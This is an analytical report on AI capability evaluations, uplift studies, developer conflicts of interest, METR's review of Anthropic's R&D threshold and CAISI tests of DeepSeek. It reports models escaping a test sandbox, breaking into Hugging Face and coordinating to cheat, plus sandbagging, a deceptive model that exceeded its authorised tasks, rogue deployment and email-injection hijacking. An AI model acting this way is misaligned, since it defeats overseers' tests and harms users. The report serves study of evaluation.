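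*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 153 novices who worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked without instruction on harmless tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. Of the 77 who had AI models, 4 (5.2%) finished the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 (6.6%) of the 76 who had only the internet.

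Participants in these two studies used many of the same models, so a tester in 2025 could have reported a fourfold gain by setting written problems or no gain by setting laboratory work. The difference in results is probably real, but the written study was weaker. It had 57 participants, and Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned only 47 of them to a condition.

Laboratory work is closer to the real act, but it also involves choices. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. But they barred participants from studying at home and stopped after 39 four-hour sessions, while an attacker could keep trying.

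### Getting the model to do its best

The way evaluators elicit a model's capabilities can change a result more than switching to a new model does. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example from computer security. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of a certain class in one benchmark. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and a better workflow, it exploited 71% with a single attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

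Testers who want to know the worst a model could do switch off its refusals, give it tools and let skilled people prompt it. Testers who want to know what the public could do with it leave the safeguards on and recruit ordinary users, which usually makes the model look safer. Hong and colleagues combined these approaches. They used models without the usual safety filters and gave participants four hours of training, but let them use the models as they liked. Two in five participants never showed a model a picture of their work. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. An uplift study measures the person and the model together, so its result may rise as people get better at using AI, even if the model stays the same.

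In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) re-examined the laboratory trial's chat transcripts and notebooks. Some readers had taken the trial as proof that no chatbot can make up for a lack of laboratory skill. Others thought the models of 2025 weren't good enough. The disagreement depended partly on one task, in which participants had to make a choice at a computer before the practical work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having chosen correctly, of whom 12 (21%) succeeded. The notebooks showed that only 29 ended up using a plan that could have worked, which makes the success rate 41%. Models had often given wrong advice at this step.

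Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and they think a new trial could show more uplift. That is plausible, but the 41% may overstate how well novices in general would do, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work.

### Compared with whom?

Uplift is the difference between how well people do with a model and how well a comparison group does without it, so it depends as much on what the comparison group may use as on the model. OpenAI and Hong et al. both gave the comparison group the internet without AI, and Hong et al. had to block the AI summaries that search engines now show. This comparison counts everything that AI can add as uplift from the new model. But few people in 2026 would have to work without AI, and an attacker who could not get the newest model would probably use an older one.

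METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot unrelated to weapons, uses an older model as the baseline. Participants spent eight hours making a piece of AI training software run faster, with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast. Comparing Fable 5 with no AI would presumably have shown a larger gain.

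For a decision about releasing one model, the older model seems the better baseline, because it would still be available if the new one were withheld. But small increases between models can add up to a large one that no single comparison shows. Wei calls this the "boiling frog" problem. Suppose a rule requires action when a model raises novices' success by 10 percentage points over its predecessor, and each of five successive models adds 6 points. Success could then rise from 20% to 50% without any model triggering the rule.

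### Has the difference been shown?

Consider an invented trial with 25 people per group, the size of OpenAI's groups. Without the model 5 of 25 succeed (20%), and with it 10 of 25 do (40%). The difference is 20 percentage points, and the usual approximate 95% interval is

0.20 ± 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8/25 + 0.4 × 0.6/25) = 0.20 ± 0.25,

or from about −5 to +45 points. Because the interval includes zero, one report can put "no significant uplift" in its headline. Another can say "success doubled". Both are accurate, and both leave out something important. A reader of the first headline would not learn that the data are compatible with a very large effect, and a reader of the second would not learn that they are compatible with none.

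The trial was also too small for its purpose. If the model really raised success from 20% to 40%, a trial of this size would find a significant difference only about one time in three. To find it four times in five, the testers would need about 80 people per group.

Hong and colleagues had nearly that many and still ran into the problem. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27% in a survey. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Combining results from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a moderate hindrance and a substantial benefit, but it makes a fourfold gain in the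 laboratory look unlikely for those models and users.

The choice of which participants to count can change whether a result is statistically significant. On one task, 68.8% of the model group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, a difference that just missed significance (p = 0.059). When Hong and colleagues left out people who had missed too many sessions, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant (p = 0.025). They treated the analysis of everyone as the main one, which is safer because people who drop out of one group may differ from those who drop out of the other.

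Critics objected to another of OpenAI's choices, its use of the Bonferroni correction. If there are no real differences, a study that makes 20 comparisons at the usual 5% level will still find about one "significant" difference on average. The correction guards against this by dividing the 5% by the number of comparisons. With it, OpenAI found nothing significant, but said in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the footnote "extremely dubious" and thought that anyone reading the results should be worried.

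The correction is standard practice for a study with many outcomes. It reduces false alarms but makes the study more likely to miss real effects, and OpenAI itself wrote that in this field a missed danger may be much worse than a false alarm. A tester who accepts that could name one main outcome before starting, or use a looser standard such as an 80% interval, which in the invented trial runs from about 4 to 36 points and excludes zero.

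Gupta and colleagues, by contrast, set a strict rule. They counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant after correction and was at least a tenth of the scale on which experts marked the attack plans. Uplift had to meet both conditions when people wrote a plan with the model from the start, and again when they used the model to improve an existing plan. Only the radiological scenario met the rule; the chemical, biological and nuclear ones did not. The model looked dangerous in all four scenarios by another of their criteria, because experts rated at least 19% of its instruction as expert-level in each. Amazon then added training and filters and retested the model, which no longer exceeded the thresholds.

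### The sentence that reports the result

Writers can also change how large an effect looks by their choice of measure. CSIS reports a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 20% had succeeded without the model, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% succeeded with it, or 2.7 times as many. Both figures would describe the same result, but hurried readers will probably take "4.7 times the odds" to mean that nearly five times as many people succeeded.

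An evaluation's conclusion may also go further than its tasks can support. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) advise policymakers to ask what is being claimed, what was tested and whether the two match. By this standard, a study of written answers is not enough to show that AI can help novices make a virus, nor is a study of 15 teams using models from 2023 enough to show that AI cannot help terrorists.

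Even a carefully worded finding may not settle much. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht calls this the "rabbit-duck problem", after the drawing that people can see as either animal. A typical finding is that a model did something alarming under certain conditions. People who already feared the behaviour focus on what the model did, while those who didn't fear it say that of course the model did it, because the testers asked it to. Reactions to OpenAI's study split this way. Semafor ran the reassuring headline *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*, though its article also quoted a suspicion that OpenAI was trying to calm lawmakers. Marcus found the same numbers frightening.

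### What a failed test leaves open

If a model does something in a test, it can do it. If it fails, the testers may have asked badly, lacked the right tools or set an unsuitable task. Barnett and Thiergart therefore say that evaluations put a lower bound on a model's abilities but cannot put an upper bound on them. To get from a failed test to a claim of safety, a developer must add at least three assumptions:

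- The testers have thought of every route to harm that an attacker could find.
- Anyone who could do the real harm with the model could also do the proxy task, so failure on the proxy rules out the harm.
- The testers got as much out of the model as an attacker would.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people if the testers have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. This no longer works if the developer publishes the model's weights or somebody steals them, because attackers can then modify the model too. They see no way at present to justify the third assumption for an AI system acting on its own, since the system might use abilities that no tester had found. They want regulators to make developers publish and defend their assumptions.

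They also write that a failed test is not strong evidence that an ability is missing. How strong the evidence is depends on how hard the testers tried to elicit the ability. Suppose testers think a model is equally likely to have or lack an ability, and their methods would reveal it 80% of the time if present. After a failed test, the probability that the model has it falls from 50% to 17%. If their methods would reveal it only 20% of the time, the probability falls only to 44%. When testers report that "we found no dangerous capability" without describing how they tried to elicit it, readers can't tell which of these situations applies.

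A failed test is even weaker evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability if the model can tell when it is being tested. Barnett and Thiergart discuss the possibility that such a model deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. In the example, if a model with the ability would hide it half the time, a method that would otherwise reveal it 80% of the time does so only 40% of the time. The chance that a model has the ability despite failing the test is then 38% instead of 17%. Testers can train a model on examples of the task to force it to show what it can do, but this does not work for abilities that no human can demonstrate.

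In a July 2026 incident, models acted on an awareness of being tested, though they did so to improve their scores. According to CSIS, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and obtained information that helped them cheat. By one timeline that CSIS cites, models in training had used shared infrastructure weeks earlier to coordinate cheating on tasks that had accidentally been made impossible. OpenAI fixed the immediate flaws, but within days the agents had rebuilt their communication channel, which they later used in the attack. Such cheating can make a model look more capable at the task than it is, although the break-in itself demonstrated serious hacking ability. Sandbagging would make a model look less capable, which is the error that matters for a claim of safety. The incident does not show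 that any model has hidden a dangerous ability, but it does mean testers can no longer assume that a model will simply do the task it is given.

### When relevance becomes selection

Wei advises testing capabilities that would prompt policymakers to act. He would link a test to tools that governments already have, such as export controls or the Biological Weapons Convention. A score alone means little to a minister, so he would also link it to an explicit account of how harm would follow.

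An evaluation result can attract attention without being informative. Leicht argues that journalists and social media reward frightening results, and that a model misbehaving in 1% of runs makes almost as good a headline as one misbehaving in 50%. Developers may also like such results, because they make a product look powerful. Mayne, in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, considers the argument that "scary demos" are worth their exaggerations because they attract money and talent to AI safety. He thinks they probably bring in more money and talent than they misdirect, but that they damage the field's credibility and draw resources to whichever threats make the best demonstrations.

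A tester can also choose a test to reassure people. A long laboratory task that almost nobody completes is likely to show no significant difference whatever the model can do, especially with few participants. Zhang and colleagues found a large gain on problems solved at a computer, while Hong and colleagues found no significant gain in finishing the laboratory sequence. Anyone planning a biology study now knows about both findings, so they can partly determine the result by choosing the method.

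An agency can reasonably choose what to evaluate based on which policies the results could inform, but it biases the evaluation if it chooses tests for the results it expects. For example, testing biological uplift is useful because governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA. The agency would bias that evaluation if it commissioned only written tasks because it expected the results to support stricter screening, or only a small laboratory trial because it expected the opposite. It could avoid this by running both kinds of test on the same model and publishing the results together, though laboratory trials are slow and expensive.

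Selection is harder to notice when testers are choosing which harms to test for. If they study only the dangers that officials already care about, there will be no alarming results about the others. An official may then take the lack of alarming results as a sign of safety, when nobody has tested the model for those dangers.

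## When do developers' own evaluations serve the developer?

Much of the published evidence about a new AI model comes from the company selling it, or from outside groups to which the company has given access. The company can gain whether or not the tests find dangerous capabilities. If a model tests below a capability threshold, the developer can release it without the delay or extra safeguards that its safety framework would otherwise require. If it tests as dangerous, customers and investors learn that it is powerful, and lawmakers may pass rules that a rich company can meet more easily than its rivals.

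A suspicious reader can find a motive behind any result. Asking how much a result hurt the developer is more useful, and the answer depends partly on the kind of result. Leicht separates findings about what a model can do from findings about what it tends to do. Writing around the time of OpenAI's o1 model, he thought OpenAI gained even from evidence that its models could scheme, because scheming takes planning ability. Such a gain is less plausible now that businesses let AI agents do real work. A model that can break into computers may impress a bank, but the bank is unlikely to want one that deceives its users.

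Evaluation groups have interests too. Leicht points out that many prominent groups share funders with policy organisations that campaign for mandatory evaluations, so those organisations are in effect lobbying for their sister groups' income. Dan Hendrycks, who helped draft SB 1047, California's failed 2024 AI safety bill, was also involved in Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. He later resolved the conflict of interest, but Leicht thinks the bill lost support because of it. Leicht would prefer evaluation companies to sell a purely technical service and leave others to decide when to require it. This would work only if somebody other than the developer chose and paid the testers.

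### How a company's test acquires authority

A formal technical standard is an agreed way of doing something, which experts develop and a recognised body approves. The International Organization for Standardization, for example, has voting rules and requires a balance between interested parties such as manufacturers, buyers and regulators. In most industries, evaluations then check whether a product meets the standard. Abdu and Jacobs argue that AI companies evaluate their products without an agreed standard, so a company's own evaluation takes its place. A company that writes a test for child safety or election misinformation also comes to look like an expert on children or elections.

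Abdu and Jacobs don't think turning evaluations into formal standards would solve the problem. From around the 1980s, groups of private firms set standards faster by leaving other interests out, and large companies have sometimes pushed for complicated standards that raise their competitors' costs. Abdu and Jacobs want standards to be agreed before evaluations are done, with representatives of the public involved in both. But formal agreement is slow, and a standard that took three years to negotiate would describe models that are no longer used. Their evidence is mostly about how companies and governments talk. It explains how a company's test could gain undeserved authority, but not how often officials have mistakenly relied on one.

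### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture originally meant that a regulator had come to serve the industry it oversees. In AI, critics mostly use the term to accuse a company of exaggerating danger to obtain rules that hurt its competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a "regulatory frenzy" in the states that was damaging start-ups. A month later, Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its model Claude to automate most of a spying campaign, and a US senator called for urgent regulation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the senator, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." He said they were using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated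 out of existence.

A later version of the charge concerns outside evaluators. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators such as METR the same access as an employee, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could take away any powers METR had. Gyges wrote that the proposal "looks like an attempt to evade oversight".

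Amodei had answered Sacks by pointing to SB 53, a 2025 California law that Anthropic supported. Its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it seems unlikely to crush start-ups. That threshold is a weaker answer to LeCun, because his employer, Meta, was a large company that published its models' weights. But the law mostly requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and a company can do both while still releasing its models' weights. The accusers also had interests of their own, since Sacks was a technology investor and Meta stood to lose from limits on open models. Who gained from the studies does not settle whether they were dubious. The danger of AI hacking is real, whatever Anthropic gains by warning about it, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

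Sincere concern and capture can also coexist. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle illustrated this with laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers for profit. A company can have both motives, so the evidence would have to show whether it would support the same rule if the rule left it worse off than its rivals.

Lobbying records are useful evidence because a company may ask for different things in private than in public. On SB 1047, Anthropic asked legislators to drop the state's power to act before any harm had occurred, and later wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A company that wanted heavy rules to burden its competitors would be unlikely to ask for lighter ones. The request does fit a milder suspicion, that the company wanted rules light enough to accept and a reputation for having supported them. Measuring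 what compliance costs large and small developers would test the charge further, as would internal messages showing whether staff believed the warnings they published.

It would also be evidence of sincerity if a company slowed down while its competitors did not. Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus for selling its shares to the public, suggests that it won't. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company will accept embedded evaluators unilaterally but wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. An industry-wide slowdown could protect a leading company's position, but a company that sincerely feared being overtaken by less careful rivals would ask for the same thing. Distinguishing these motives would require seeing whether the company supported a limit that bound the leader first and let others catch up.

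### Thresholds that the tested company can change

Developers write their own safety frameworks and can revise them. Anthropic's first, from September 2023, promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, the company narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet, so that it no longer covered theft of the model's weights by employees who already had access to the systems holding them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, arguing that the world could be less safe if careful developers stopped and careless ones did not. In the same revision it began to publish regular risk reports, some with outside review.

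OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its framework dropped persuasion from the tracked capabilities. It also allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Such a clause still lets one company's carelessness lower another's standard, and if every developer had one, each could cite the others to justify relaxing its own requirements.

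Revising a framework does not by itself show bad faith, since a company that never did so would be stuck with guesses from 2023. A revision is suspicious when it loosens a requirement shortly before the company releases a model that might not have met it. Anthropic's change of May 2025 fits that description, though the company made it openly, and few organisations can stop determined insiders. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish and justify any material change to their frameworks within 30 days, which makes changes easier to notice but does not prevent them.

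Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for the automation of AI research. The threshold for automating AI research became the subject of the year's best-documented dispute over what a developer reported about itself.

### Anthropic and the factor of two

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version of Anthropic's threshold that took effect in July. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes its models' capabilities improving, or expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

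In its public August report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research markedly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR was allowed to read. There, the company put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

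In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold meant as an early warning. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's previous report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence.

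The August sentence was defensible as a central estimate, but Anthropic left out the doubt and so gave the public a firmer reassurance than its staff had given METR.

METR published a fuller investigation on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on it. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models itself.

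Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence was an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. METR's estimates of the speed-up varied with the method:

| Basis | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Overall judgment of most of the team | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |
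| Anthropic's models on the index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The index with other developers' models included | 1.4 |

The threshold of 2 lies well inside the first three ranges, so the published data could not show whether Anthropic had crossed it. METR also used a different baseline, an average over nineteen months. Anthropic's threshold uses the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, which may be harder to double. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted text, still judged that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

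METR also based its conclusion on other evidence, most of which the public cannot see. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR's evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's safety framework, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

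Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a method that doubles the speed of research would be valuable to a competitor. But secrecy here serves both its commercial interest and the public's interest in not spreading such methods, and readers can't tell which was the reason for any particular redaction. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets METR as implying that the hidden evidence is stronger than the published evidence. He supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company, which would let legislators read the evidence in confidence without Anthropic being able to withdraw their access.

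The second half of the threshold depends on why research has sped up. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. He uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45.

If AI makes researchers four times as productive and computing power stays the same, progress is 4^0.55, or 2.1, times as fast. If the company also buys four times as much computing power to test the researchers' extra ideas, progress is four times as fast. Some people would credit the whole gain to AI, because the company would not have bought the computing power otherwise, while others would count the purchase separately. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training models, but Tadepalli is concerned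 with the computing power used for experiments. A company that judges itself against this threshold can therefore choose the accounting that gives the answer it prefers.

Anthropic's position changed within days. At the start of November, it said in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, in a document accompanying the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, it wrote that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it amended the prospectus again, this time declaring the threshold met, in wording quoted by Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The company cited "what we expect from future models" and its general pace of progress, and said it had not relied on observations of current models. Zinner notes that the 9 November document and the new prospectus can both be correct, because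 the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

The threshold counts expected progress, so Anthropic followed its own wording. Acting on an expectation is also cautious, since a warning is not much use after the event. It was also convenient for the company, which did not have to say that its August statement was wrong or that any model it was selling had crossed the threshold. Investors may even have welcomed the news. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, which the company says it needs to do to survive against rivals.

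Even so, advertising may not be the most likely explanation for the change. A company that mainly wanted to impress investors could have announced a doubling in August, when its private estimate was already close to that. Companies that hide serious risks from investors can face lawsuits, and METR had published its findings five days before the second amendment. Both facts suggest that Anthropic made the change because outsiders were examining its claims, though it may simply have received newer data.

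### How independent was METR?

Anthropic's control over what METR could publish varied during the autumn. In September, when METR (2026) summarised its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, the company could review and edit the text before METR signed it off. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that in October the company could redact their review or stop its publication. It did neither. In November, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers about any redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted information.

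Gyges objects more to personal ties than to contracts. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside. METR depends on developers for access to their models and staff, which they can refuse, but not for money. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

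METR has nevertheless published findings that developers would not have chosen. After four companies gave it access to their best internal models, METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that AI agents inside those companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without any human knowing. Together with its criticisms of Anthropic's risk reports, this is fairly good evidence that METR does not simply approve what it is shown. It is weaker evidence that METR is neutral about AI risk, because a group that exists and raises money to study catastrophic risks has some interest in finding them. A finding would be more persuasive if it went against METR's interest as well as the developer's.

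### Results that cost the developer something

On 28 September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

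OpenAI had planned a release, got a bad evaluation result and changed the plan. This is the strongest recent evidence that developers' evaluations can change their decisions, not only justify decisions they have already made. The result was also poor advertising, because it showed the model to be unreliable.

However, OpenAI also had reasons to withhold the model. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face only two months earlier, and another incident could have harmed the company far more than a delay. Customers did not have to wait long, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. The company also wrote the tests, set the standard and judged the result. Outsiders have no list of its other models that did badly in such tests, so they can't tell whether it usually withholds such models.

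The same problem affects some broader counter-evidence. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. But she argues that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and that companies don't make claims about it in a form that an auditor could confirm or refute. A model may do well on a test of good behaviour because training taught it to pass that test. Cotra concludes that the industry cannot build safety standards on judgments that outsiders can't examine.

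### Do evaluations take the place of regulation?

Some people who want governments to ban superintelligence oppose voluntary evaluation altogether. They argue that a dangerous result makes no difference unless a law forces the developer to act on it, and that money and talent spent on testing would do more good in campaigns for such laws. They also object that evaluations reverse the burden of proof by making the public show that a particular model is dangerous, when the company should have to show that it is safe. Evaluators who depend on the company for access are then badly placed to demand anything stronger.

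Leicht, who supports evaluations, has a related worry that people will learn to ignore alarming results if developers keep releasing the models anyway and nothing terrible follows. In his view, either the models are dangerous and evaluators should be demanding that companies withhold them, or the results are only early signs of a trend and the alarm is overdone. He suggests that evaluators give a plain recommendation with each evaluation, from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations", and say whether the finding concerns the model itself or the direction of progress. Such recommendations would let people check later whether anyone had raised a false alarm.

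The best argument for developers' own evaluations is that a law against releasing dangerous models would mean little if nobody could test for danger. American drug regulation grew in a similar way. Companies had to submit evidence of safety from 1938, but Congress didn't require proof that a drug worked until 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. By then it could give that job to an agency with staff and experience. AI laws have also begun to appear alongside voluntary testing. California and New York have both passed one, and the European Union's code of practice under its AI Act calls for outside evaluation of the most capable models.

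These laws are evidence against the claim that evaluations have prevented regulation, though nobody can know whether campaigners would have won stronger laws if there had been no evaluations. The objection about consequences is stronger. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published safety framework, but lets the developer set the thresholds and decide what happens when a model crosses one.

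## How did US government tests of Chinese models enter trade and security policy?

A government testing body has no model to sell, so it avoids the conflict of interest that developers face when they test their own models. It may still prefer one result to another. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the Commerce Department. That department promotes American industry and keeps the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply to named foreign organisations.

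### A mandate to compare

Members of Congress asked for comparisons with China before the White House did. John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the leaders of the House of Representatives' China committee, urged CAISI to test Chinese models against American ones when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. Lokmat Times reports that they wanted the whole government to work towards "enduring US dominance in frontier AI development".

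The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) then directed CAISI to study Chinese frontier models "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and to publish evaluations "as appropriate", which lets officials withhold results. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page that uses CAISI's newest name, lists wider standing duties, including comparing American and "adversary" systems, tracking the adoption of foreign systems and looking for backdoors.

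Congress also gave NIST $10 million for the 2026 financial year to evaluate Chinese frontier models and estimate the gap between the US and China, according to The Star's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China’s AI capabilities* (2026). The advocacy group FDD Action (2025) had already called for regular assessments that policymakers could use to design export controls.

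### DeepSeek in September 2025

CAISI's first big comparison set three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. As NIST reported, the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every performance benchmark, and solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks. The other main findings were:

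- **Hijacking.** An AI agent that reads a user's email may obey instructions that an attacker has hidden there. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to do so as American frontier models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.
- **Jailbreaking.** When testers used a common trick for getting round refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
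- **Cost.** One American model did similar work for 35% less on average, across 13 benchmarks.
- **Narratives.** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

NIST's press release gave the hijacking result only as a ratio. "Twelve times as likely" could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%, and a company choosing a model would want to know which.

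The hijacking result supports a warning that a company that lets a DeepSeek agent read its email runs a greater risk of losing its passwords, though the danger comes from whoever sent the email, not necessarily from the Chinese government. Lutnick's conclusion that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted" was much broader. CAISI had tested models from only one Chinese developer, while "foreign AI" would also include French models. It also had not studied what a supplier or its government could later change or withhold.

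A later test showed that not all Chinese models had the hijacking problem. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked that model, which comes from another Chinese developer. However, attacks that CAISI tailored to the model succeeded sooner than attacks on closed American models.

Politicians used the DeepSeek results to promote an existing bill. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes Representative Darin LaHood, who hoped the findings would bring "more bipartisan support" for a ban on DeepSeek on government devices.

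### A hit piece?

Eric Hartford, who builds uncensored open models and so has a stake too, called NIST's evaluation of DeepSeek "a political hit piece disguised as science" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He stressed that NIST had shown no evidence of backdoors, spyware or data theft in DeepSeek's weights, the files that anyone can download to run the model.

Several of Hartford's objections fail. He wrote that CAISI had left other open models out of the comparison, but it included gpt-oss, which is open. He also accused NIST of confusing DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, with the downloaded weights, which don't. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the weights locally, so its results describe the downloaded models. Hartford invites readers to run the weights themselves and check that no data leaves the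 machine. This check would miss hijacking, because a hijacked agent sends data out through the email account or other tools its user gave it.

Other objections are stronger. CAISI tested for Chinese political narratives but not American ones, so its results can't show whose models are more biased. Outsiders can't rerun a private benchmark, although keeping the questions private also stops developers from training on them. Hartford seems right to read Lutnick's statement as industrial policy, but he is wrong to treat the politics of the announcement as evidence that the measurements were false.

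A later evaluation showed that the narrative finding also depends on the language of the question. In December 2025 CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese but only 7% in English. An American business that uses such a model in English therefore has less to worry about than the Chinese results suggest.

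### Eight months behind, or two?

The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that CAISI (2026) published on 1 May allows a closer look, because the main scores and the method appear together. CAISI treated AI models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI used a one-parameter item response model, in which tasks differ only in difficulty and an AI model has an even chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals the AI model's ability. CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converted the abilities to a scale on which a 200-point increase roughly triples the odds of success.

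V4 scored 800 on this scale, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each give or take about 28. On a task that V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. CAISI also expressed the result as a lag of about eight months, because V4 performed much like GPT-5, which had come out that much earlier. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months, since they put V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

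The two sides had used different tests. CAISI's suite included two that DeepSeek could not have practised on in full: a largely private set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI-2, and PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another language. It also included a set of hacking puzzles, CTF-Archive-Diamond. These are the percentages CAISI published:

| Domain | Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
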